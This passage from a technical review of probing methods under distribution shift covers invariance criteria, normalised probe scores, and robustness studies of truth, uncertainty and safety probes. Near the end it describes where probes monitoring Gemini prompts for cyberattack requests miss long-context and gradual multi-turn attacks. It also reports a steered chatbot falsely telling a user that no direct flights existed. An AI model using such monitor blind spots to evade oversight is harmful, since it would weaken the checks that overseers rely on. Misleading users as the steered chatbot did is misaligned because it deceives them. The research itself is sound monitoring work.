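The test data are the coloured digits mentioned earlier. Whether the digit is 5 or higher predicts a two-valued label correctly 75% of the time everywhere. Colour predicts it correctly 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The published probabilities are enough to calculate the loss of the best training-set predictor for each representation:

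| What the representation keeps | Training loss, in bits | Test loss, in bits | Latent concept shift, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit | 0.51 | 1.99 | 0.32 |
| Colour | 0.61 | 2.49 | 0.41 |
| Digit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A good criterion should keep the digit and remove the colour. The bottleneck criterion uses no information about environments, and the most predictive one-bit summary of a training image is its colour.

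The other three criteria depend on how the environments differ. Federici and colleagues made two variants of the data, one in which the frequency of digits varies between environments and one in which the frequency of labels does. The next table gives the quantity, in bits, each criterion minimises, first for a representation of the digit and then for a representation of the colour.

| Criterion | Original data | Digits vary | Labels vary |
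|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 and 0 | 0.091 and 0.001 | 0.022 and 0.037 |
| Sufficiency | 0 and 0.014 | 0 and 0.024 | 0.069 and 0.064 |
| Separation | 0 and 0.014 | 0.069 and 0.011 | 0 and 0.010 |

A criterion identifies the stable feature if its value is zero for the digit and positive for the colour. Sufficiency and separation both do this on the original data. Sufficiency also does it when digits vary, and separation also does it when labels vary. Independence never does. When Federici and colleagues optimised each criterion directly, sufficiency and separation reduced the test loss in the cases expected from the table.

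Practical training methods based on these criteria were less reliable. Invariant risk minimization, a popular method based on sufficiency, was far from the best solution when digits varied, even though sufficiency was the right criterion in that case. An adversarial method based on separation was unstable when labels varied.

All four criteria also fail if the training environments are too similar. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the label as consistently as the animal's appearance does, and none of the criteria gives a reason to ignore it.

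Independence can make matters worse. On the original data, colour and digit together reveal about 0.002 bits about the training environment, and colour alone reveals none. Dropping the digit therefore satisfies the criterion perfectly, but raises the test loss from 1.99 to 2.49 bits. The split of the shift at the layer explains the danger:

I(Y;T|Z) = I(Z,Y;T) − I(Z;T)

Making activations look alike reduces the last term, but latent concept shift must then rise unless the total shift at the layer falls by at least as much.

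Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, show when matching does help. For error rates and information in nats, the probability that a classifier's error on a new domain exceeds its average over all domains by ε or more is at most

√(I(Z;D)/2) / ε + 2L* / ε

Here D is the domain, and L* is the lowest average error that any single classifier on the layer can reach across all domains. Matching reduces the first term, so it works if L* is low. Dong and colleagues describe L* as an indicator of label noise, but merging inputs also raises it. In an equal mix of P and Q2 from the review example, L* is 0.5 even though the labels have no noise, so the bound is useless.

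Stable relations may also carry too little information to predict the label well. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) study hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. Shifts in such variables go beyond covariate shift because P(y|x) can change too. On real tabular data, ordinary training averaged 77.0% accuracy in new environments with decision trees and 73.3% with a neural network. Invariant risk minimization averaged 64.9%, and a related method 63.1%. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings for each method, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning.

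### How much does a stability assumption grant?

Another approach is to assume that the layer is stable and derive a guarantee from that. *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations* assumes that if a representation captures sufficient causes of the label, both P(y|z) and P(z) are the same in the old and new domains. Together, these determine the joint distribution of Z and Y, so the assumption already makes their mutual information equal in both domains and leaves no change to bound.

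The assumption is also much stronger than assuming covariate shift. If a layer encodes whether a statement is true and true statements become more common, P(z) changes, even if the layer still encodes truth perfectly.

The paper's bound on the estimation error also has a version without this assumption, but that version does not limit the change from one domain to the other. Although the paper presents it as a result for cases where only old data are available, the proof starts from a bound for an estimate made on m examples from the new domain. Every term in the theorem's bound shrinks to zero as m grows, so the bound would be false for an estimate from old data. In the review example, unlimited data from P give an estimate of 0.531 bits, but the layer contains no information under Q1, where half of the reviews are ironic.

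A weaker assumption is that only P(y|z) stays the same and that P covers the vectors in Q. A probe that fits perfectly on P then has no readout mismatch on Q. The information in the layer can still rise or fall, because vectors that leave the label uncertain may become more or less common.

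## If a probe scores lower on new data, has the layer lost the information?

A probe may score lower because the new inputs reveal less about the property, so a lower score does not prove that the layer has lost information. To check whether it has, Garg compares the probe's score with the best possible score from the whole input and the best possible score from a few simple features of it, all on the same data. In a controlled experiment, probe scores fell by more than a third when the inputs changed, although the layer still held as large a share of the available information as before.

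### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Some properties, such as a city's latitude, are numbers rather than labels. Researchers usually score probes for them by R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / Var(Y)

Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Let O be the simple features, which the researcher chooses in advance. The reference points are the highest R² anyone could reach from O and from the whole input X:

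floor = 1 − [average of Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − [average of Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.6 gives U = 0.25 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but U = 1 if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6.

No probe on the layer can exceed the ceiling. The prediction from X with the lowest squared error is the mean of Y given X, and its error is the average of Var(Y|X). The network computes Z from X, so a probe's prediction is also a function of X and cannot have a lower error. The floor cannot exceed the ceiling either, because the simple features are also functions of X. A probe can score below the floor, but that score is not evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond the simple features.

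The gap between the ceiling and the score is the sum of the squared-error versions of information loss and readout mismatch, the last two terms of the three-term identity. When U is near 1, both are therefore small.

### An experiment with a known ceiling

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect, such as the benefit of a drug. In Garg's experiment, each example contains 32 simulated studies. Study i reports an effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that no study reports. The best way to combine the studies is to weight each one by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The sum of these weights, S₁, is the total precision of the evidence.

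Garg trained small transformers (3,345 to 793,601 parameters) to predict the overall effect from the reported effects and sampling variances. To weight the studies correctly, a network must infer τ² from how widely the effects scatter. The probes predicted log S₁ and τ² from the network's activations. The only simple features were the sampling variances, so the headroom for log S₁ is how much inferring τ² from the effects can improve its prediction. The rules that generated the data are known, so numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling.

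The shift made the studies smaller and noisier. The median share of sampling variance in a study's total variance, σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + τ²), rose from 0.31 to 0.71. These are the results for the largest network, averaged over five training runs:

| | log S₁, before | log S₁, after | τ², before | τ², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
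| Normalised score, U | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The probe scores and their ceilings both fell on the new data, and the probes recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The small rises in U are within the variation between training runs. The representation therefore does not appear to be damaged, even though prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest networks, which had not learned the task reliably.

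The sampling variances alone give a floor of only 0.09 on log S₁, so they don't explain a probe score of 0.40. This separate check is needed because τ² matters less to the weights when sampling variance dominates, so a probe might score that high without any inference about τ².

Garg appears to have refitted the probes on the shifted data, so the experiment measures the information in the layer, not how well a frozen probe would have done. The range of τ² widened from 0–0.5 to 0–1.5, so the same reported effects now imply a different estimate of τ², and the change is not a pure covariate shift. The normalised score remains valid because the floor, ceiling and probe score all come from the same distribution.

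A network can stop working well even when U stays stable. Before the shift, the largest network's error was 1.03 times that of an ideal forecaster who knows τ², and after the shift it was 2.08 times. A plain average of the 32 effects would have had about 1.3 times the ideal error (calculated from the published settings), so the network did worse. Yet its last layer still held most of the recoverable information about precision. The problem may be in the network's final step, or in how the layer stores the effects themselves, which the probes did not test.

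A stable U also doesn't help someone who needs the probe's predictions. A drop in R² from 0.64 to 0.40 makes those predictions less useful, whatever its cause.

### Why a comparison with a baseline is not enough

Many probing studies compare a layer with a baseline but not with a ceiling. Hewitt and colleagues introduced the most careful version of this comparison, conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline together with the layer, then take the difference in performance.

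Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* explains the advantage of conditional probing over subtracting two separate scores. A baseline probe that knows only each word's identity tags 75% of the words in an example sentence correctly. It fails on "record", which occurs both as a noun and as a verb. Another representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word, and a probe on it gets 25% right. Subtracting the baseline's score gives −50 points, although the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. A probe given both gets every word right, so conditional probing credits the representation with 25 points.

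The method changed a finding about RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. In separate scores, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from word identity fades, while the rest persists into later layers.

Under a shift, however, conditional probing can mislead by making a layer seem to have lost information when there was less to add to the baseline. In the meta-analysis experiment, Garg used the sampling variances as the baseline and linear probes throughout. The gain from adding the layer fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for log S₁ and from 0.64 to 0.34 for τ². The headroom, estimated with the same kind of probe, also fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.33 and from 0.66 to 0.36. As a share of the headroom, the gain stayed at 0.95 for log S₁ and went from 0.97 to 0.95 for τ². The conditional gain correctly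 measures how much the layer adds on each dataset, but without an estimate of the headroom, one cannot tell whether there was more to add.

### Two ways for headroom to disappear

Suppose the simple features O and a hidden variable θ together determine the property, as the sampling variances and τ² determine log S₁. Headroom can then vanish because the property stops depending on θ or the input stops providing information about it. Garg proves a bound for each case.

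The first bound is

headroom ≤ [average of L² · Var(θ|O)] / Var(Y)

where L is the fastest rate at which the property changes with θ for the given simple features. If every study is very noisy, for example, adding τ² to its variance hardly changes its weight. The simple features then predict the property almost as well as the whole input does, so the floor rises towards the ceiling.

The second bound is

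headroom ≤ M² · I(X;θ|O) / (2 Var(Y))

where M is the largest change in the property that θ can cause, and I(X;θ|O) is the information, in nats, that the whole input gives about θ beyond the simple features. If this information is small, the ceiling falls towards the floor, however strongly the property depends on θ. The proof has three steps:

1. The headroom times Var(Y) equals the average squared change in the best prediction when a forecaster who knows only O learns the whole input.
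2. That change is at most M times the total variation distance between the forecaster's old and new beliefs about θ.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared distance is at most half the KL divergence between these beliefs, and the average of that divergence is I(X;θ|O).

When the property is τ² itself, all values in its range are equally likely, so M² is 12 times the variance and the bound is six times the information. The headroom of 0.40 after the shift is therefore possible only if the effects carry at least 0.07 nats (about 0.1 bits) of information about τ². The bound is uninformative once they carry more than 0.24 bits.

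Both mechanisms contributed in the experiment, but the second had the larger effect. For log S₁, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08. Noise makes τ² hard to infer because the information one study gives about it is inversely proportional to the square of the study's total variance, so doubling the variance leaves a quarter of the information.

Floors can also differ greatly between datasets of the same kind. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity analogous to log S₁. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The simple features, which describe how thoroughly each cell was sequenced, already scored 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, respectively.

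### Published probes of language models

Garg then compared the probes from four well-known studies with floors. Each floor is the score of a classifier or regression trained on the same examples as the probe but without access to the model. That classifier or regression uses counts of short runs of letters or words or, for the board game Othello, a summary of the moves. In principle, these features can contain almost everything in the input, so mutual information would barely distinguish them from the input itself. The floor measures how much a simple learner can extract from them with limited training data, so the comparison is of usable information.

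The true ceiling is unknown for most of these properties. Finding a city's coordinates from its name takes knowledge that the training examples don't contain, so the examples can't be used to estimate the ceiling. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Garg calculated U before rounding.

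| Property | Floor | Probe's score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares: mine, opponent's or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
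| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The place probes are from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted coordinates from the activations of Llama-2 models at the end of each place name. Spelling accounts for much of the raw score. The probes score well above what spelling explains at the scale of the world or the US, but not in New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number. The largest model's score there is 0.36, which lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

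Gurnee and Tegmark's test on left-out regions is consistent with this. Their error for a place is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so chance is 0.5. With the largest model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the error for places there from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance.

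In Othello, players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the best nonlinear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine these two facts, as in the earlier example with the city unit and the "not" unit.

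Garg's richest floor for Othello uses who placed each disc but doesn't simulate flips. This floor is more accurate than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of what flips add. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45%, but it was trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study by Li and colleagues. The 1.7% error reported in that study would correspond to roughly 90% against the same floor. The 45% figure therefore seems to come from the probe's training rather than from the layer.

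Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) trained probes to separate true from false statements on simple topics. Predicting truth from wording alone gives near-chance accuracy on most of their datasets, but 97% to 99% on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because these are usually true when the first number is large. Training and testing a probe on these comparisons therefore provides little evidence about whether a layer represents truth.

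Transfer to another dataset is a stronger test, because verbal cues from one topic rarely help with another. The fair comparison for a frozen probe is a frozen floor, so Garg also trained the wording classifier on the old dataset and applied it unchanged to the new one. These are the results for two sizes of Llama-2:

| Training data | Test data | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
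| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two transfers are good evidence that the layer represents truth in a way that wording cannot explain. In the last two, cues from the training data predict the wrong answers on the test data, so the floor is below chance and U has no useful meaning. Reversing the answers of the probe that scored 0.07 would make it right 93% of the time, so its low accuracy does not show that the layer has lost the information. Marks and Tegmark observed that true and false comparisons separate in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model.

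The probes for user attributes have the least room to outperform a classifier that uses only the words. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to read these attributes from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which they took as a sign that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text. But Garg's word-based classifier reaches 92% to 98% on the same conversations, and no probe differs from it by more than the margin of error.

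The classifier partly learned the writing style of the model that played the user. When it was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2, its score fell to between 76% and 90%. The models playing users were told to make the attribute show, so we can't tell from these conversations whether the chatbot infers anything about its users.

Several other studies now report floors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's score as evidence only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a small margin for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin is larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow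 Probes* (2026), where the probe scored 0.97 and word counts scored 0.83, because word counts miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". Under shift, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-based classifier trained on synthetic data did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

A probe's margin over a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a baseline using word statistics. If the text always determined the emotion, the probe's 9-point margin would be 20% of the possible improvement over the baseline. If even an ideal reader could get only 70% right, the same margin would be 58% of the possible improvement.

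### Limits of the normalised score

U depends on the choice of simple features. In Othello, a floor using only the square's position and the number of moves so far reaches 0.62, and the linear probe for black and white then recovers 33% of the headroom. Adding who placed each disc raises the floor to 0.80 and makes U negative. Both results are correct, but they compare the probe with different floors. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe's score and, when there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors from the simplest to the richest.

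Errors in the ceiling matter more for questions about shift. A weak estimation method gives a ceiling that is too low, which inflates U. In the meta-analysis experiment before the shift, linear regression estimated the ceiling for log S₁ at 0.63 instead of 0.82. The linear probe's score of 0.60 therefore gave a U of 0.95, whereas the exact reference points give 0.73. If the estimated ceiling is further below the true one on the new data than on the old, U can stay level even though the layer has lost information. Estimating the ceiling for either the old or the new data also requires labelled data from that distribution.

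For the published probes, setting the ceiling to 1 makes a positive U too low. The floor has the opposite effect, because a better text classifier would raise it and reduce U. When the headroom is small, U becomes unstable and the raw scores are more informative. For example, with a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, a change of 0.01 in the probe's accuracy changes U by 0.5.

Finally, U does not measure whether the network uses the information. Hewitt considers this acceptable, since people may later adapt the network or build its representations into other systems. Explaining the network's behaviour requires intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding their probe's directions to the activations to change the owner of a disc. Judged by the altered board, the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves fell from 2.72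 to 0.10.

Less accurate probes can do better on such tests. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's last message. These probes were less accurate than the first set, and all of them scored below Garg's floor. But they were better at steering the chatbot, changing its answers in the intended direction on 93% to 100% of test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

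## What happens to probes in language models when the inputs change?

Frozen probes on language models usually do much worse on new datasets. When researchers train a new probe on the new data, it often does well, which suggests that the layer still holds the information but that the old probe no longer fits. The drop ranges from almost nothing to complete failure, and in some studies the labels change along with the inputs.

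These studies all report error rates, or scores for how well a probe ranks or grades its inputs, rather than the probe's gain in bits, so the three-term identity applies to them only by analogy. A ranking score also doesn't measure all of the readout mismatch. If a probe becomes far too confident on new data but keeps the inputs in the same order, its gain in bits falls while its ranking score stays the same.

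### Uncertainty probes at five levels of shift

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their test suite, ProbeDrift, has six test sets. Three ask questions with answers of about two words. The other three ask for news summaries or answers to biomedical questions, with about 37 words per answer. For each test set, they trained probes on five kinds of data:

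- other examples from the same dataset (in distribution)
- a mix of nine other datasets that covers both question answering and summarisation (leave-one-out)
- one other dataset for the same task
- several datasets for the other task
- one dataset for the other task

The researchers trained each probe on 1,800 examples. A separate model, AlignScore, graded each answer by how well it agreed with a reference answer. To score a probe, the researchers discarded answers, starting with those to which the probe assigned the most uncertainty, and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. As before, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is chance.

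The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks that read the activations of one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, so it needs no training.

| | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
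| Short answers: middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short answers: final-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short answers: model's own confidence | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long answers: final-layer probe | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Long answers: model's own confidence | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

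This design isolates readout mismatch unusually well because only the probe's training data differ between columns. The test set is the same, so the information in the inputs and the amount the layer loses are also the same. The in-distribution probe serves as a refitted probe, and comparing it with the others in the same row shows how much performance drops when the readout is trained on other data.

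A check with simple linear models gave a similar result. A linear model trained on the biomedical questions ranked unseen test answers from that dataset with a correlation of 0.35. One trained on the nine other datasets reached 0.62 on its training examples but −0.07 on the biomedical questions.

The cause of the mismatch is unclear because topic, task, answer length and difficulty change together. The order of the columns is also not a reliable measure of distance. On short answers, training on MedQUAD, a dataset for the same task, gave worse results than training on a dataset for the other task. MedQUAD contains medical questions, while the test questions are mostly about general knowledge, school science, or short stories and articles.

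It is also uncertain whether these are covariate shifts. The same model graded all the answers, but it used reference answers that are not part of the probe's input, and it gave low scores to biomedical answers that said only "yes" or "no". The choice of grader greatly affects the results for long answers, and the near-total failure there is partly due to AlignScore. With AlignScore, the middle-layer probe's score on the biomedical questions fell from 0.39 in distribution to 0.04 in the leave-one-out test. With GPT-5 as the grader for both training and testing, it fell from 0.69 to 0.31. Probes trained on GPT-5's grades scored −0.08 against AlignScore's grades even on the same dataset, so the two graders measure different properties.

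For detecting wrong answers, the comparison with the baseline, the model's own confidence, is more discouraging than the drop itself. On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline in distribution but loses to it under every shift. Of the 11 methods tested on Llama, only one beat the baseline under any shift, scoring 0.59 in the leave-one-out test, and that method is partly based on the model's confidence.

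Most of these figures come from a single training run. On three of the test sets, five runs of the middle-layer probe averaged 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and 0.22 after training on the other task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 in the single run. The general pattern is the same, but when the inputs change, small differences between methods mean little.

### Design choices that matter only under shift

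Several choices made almost no difference on inputs from the training distribution but a large difference on other inputs. The figures are averages over two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and three test sets.

Probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 in distribution, compared with 0.52 for probes on the last layer, but their average scores under shift were 0.27 and 0.06. Probes that averaged the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 in distribution, and probes that used only the answer's last token scored 0.57. After training on the other task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Someone choosing between these designs on in-distribution data would therefore see little reason to prefer the ones that do better under shift.

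Larger or more elaborate probes did not transfer noticeably better. How well linear probes transferred depended on how Stacey and colleagues fitted them. A linear probe trained on the other task scored 0.26 when fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, and 0.05 when fitted with an exact formula for the best-fitting weights. Both probes come from the same family, so a bound that depends only on the family and the error on the training distribution may not distinguish them. Because the layer has far more coordinates than the probe had training examples, many linear rules fit those examples equally well but predict differently on new inputs.

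The researchers also built a hybrid that relies more on the model's confidence the further an input's activations lie from the training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 in distribution and between 0.57 and 0.61 under shift. The hybrid can help only if the model's confidence is reliable on inputs where the probe fails. On long answers, that confidence is no better than chance, and the hybrid scored 0.20 in distribution, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone.

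### Separating style, specialty and corpus

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to change one thing at a time. They took 500 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet comment. In the clinical note style, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

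They trained linear probes on the textbook versions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. The probes averaged 0.775 on unseen textbook examples. The average drops were:

- 0.03 for new medical specialties, after training on seven specialties and testing on eight others
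- 0.10 for new writing styles
- 0.12 for MMLU-medical, a different set of exam questions
- 0.21 for MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, where the score was close to chance

The difference between changing the style and changing the corpus is smaller than these figures suggest. For each style, Mishra and colleagues used the layer that scored best on that style, which requires labelled examples of it, but for the other exams they used the layer that scored best on the textbook versions. When the styles are tested with that same layer, the average drop is 0.16.

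They also trained probes on each style separately, which shows how much refitting helps. These scores are averages over the four models on the same 100 unseen facts:

| Style of the test data | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on the same style |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Casual comment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Refitting the probe recovers the whole drop for the patient style, so the cause was readout mismatch. It recovers about a third of the drop for clinical notes. The rest could occur because the layer loses information, because no linear probe can express the relation, or because the terse notes leave out details. Each model's score is uncertain by about 0.06, so the split is approximate.

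Changing the style is close to a pure covariate shift, because rewording a question should not change which answer is right. The main danger is that Claude may silently correct a wrong answer while rewriting it. When Mishra and colleagues removed doubtful rewrites, the average drop changed by at most 0.0023.

The failure on MedMCQA is harder to explain. To test whether the format was the cause, the researchers turned 100 of its short questions into case descriptions like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The probe scored 0.559 on these and 0.561 on the original questions. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the same probe scored 0.73, and a probe trained on such rewrites scored 0.77. By elimination, the researchers attribute the failure to how the items were constructed, most plausibly to how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

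But the rewriting also added a simple cue, because Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that used only the number of words scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten versions and 0.52 on the original MedMCQA questions. Part of the drop in the probe's score on the original questions may therefore come from losing this cue. Length cannot fully explain the probe's success, though. On 84 questions that patients had posted online, where the word count scored 0.51, the probe still reached 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the smaller ones.

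Without a refitted probe's score on the original MedMCQA questions, we can't separate a loss of information from a mismatch between the probe and how the model encodes that information. It is also unclear whether only the inputs changed (a pure covariate shift), since the two exams come from different countries, where the best next step in treatment may differ. The patients' posts differ more from MedQA on the surface than MedMCQA does, but the probe transferred better to the posts on the larger models, so surface distance was a poor guide to transfer.

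A probe can still rank answers fairly well in a new style while almost all its scores fall on one side of the old threshold, a practical problem that ranking scores don't measure. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patients, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual comments.

### Short requests in very long prompts

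A probe used to raise alarms needs a fixed threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, and set the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's maximum length, about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

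| How the probe combines tokens | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with weights computed from the activations | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

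The last row shows a refitted probe of the same design as the one that missed 88% of long attacks. The refitted probe succeeded, so the activations still contained the information and the earlier probe's failure was readout mismatch. Here the representation is the activations for all tokens in the prompt, not a single vector.

The ten-token probe found almost all the attacks even though it wasn't trained on long prompts, so the activations for a harmful request must look much the same in a long prompt as in a short one. Averaging causes the failure, because a few dozen harmful tokens barely change the average of a million. The ten-token design also avoids training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources.

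Taking the maximum score across tokens makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that could trigger the probe. One probe that used only the highest-scoring token for each of its components missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

The change in length is close to a pure covariate shift, because Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by adding harmless code to requests whose labels they already knew. Putting a code repository in front of an attack doesn't change its label.

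Their results are harder to interpret for attacks spread over long conversations, in which the user starts with innocent questions and gradually becomes malicious. The weighted-average probe missed 36% of these attacks and the ten-token probe missed 26%. The training data already included artificial conversations of this kind, so the shift was not new to the probes, and some of the difficulty may lie in the conversations themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the whole text, missed only 13.5%, but it also raised false alarms on 19.7% of the harmless conversations, compared with 3.3% for the weighted-average probe. Because the two balance misses against false alarms differently, Flash's result does not give a usable ceiling, and none of the three terms can be isolated.

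### When the labels change too

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tests probes that predict how well a learner knows a language from an essay written in it. The 6,049 essays come from nine collections in seven languages, and each essay has a level on the European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2. The researchers trained five kinds of probe on seven models that turn texts into vectors and have 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the probes by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0.

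With all nine collections in the training data, the probes averaged 0.587 on unseen essays. When the researchers left the collection used for testing out of the training data, the average fell to 0.379. The score of a baseline that uses only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

The levels are unevenly spread across the collections. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, while only one of the 488 essays in one English collection is below it. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well by recognising the language or the exam topic. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think this is largely what happened. If so, it is an extreme case of readout mismatch, because the link between topic and level holds only in the collections where the probe learned it.

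However, the rule for assigning levels also changes between collections. In two of them, the level is the average of three raters' judgements. In another, 37 judges compared essays in pairs. In a fourth, it is the level of the student's course, so a weak essay from a student on a B2 course counts as B2, though raters might have called it B1. This change in the rule is called concept shift. Even if a probe learned one collection's standards perfectly, its predictions would not always match the levels assigned in the others.

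There are no refitted probes for the individual collections either, so the drop could come from any of the three terms. The baseline also drops, but that doesn't identify the cause, because the simple features may be less informative about the level in the new essays, or the old rule for using them may no longer fit. Essay length, for example, depends on what the exam asks for.

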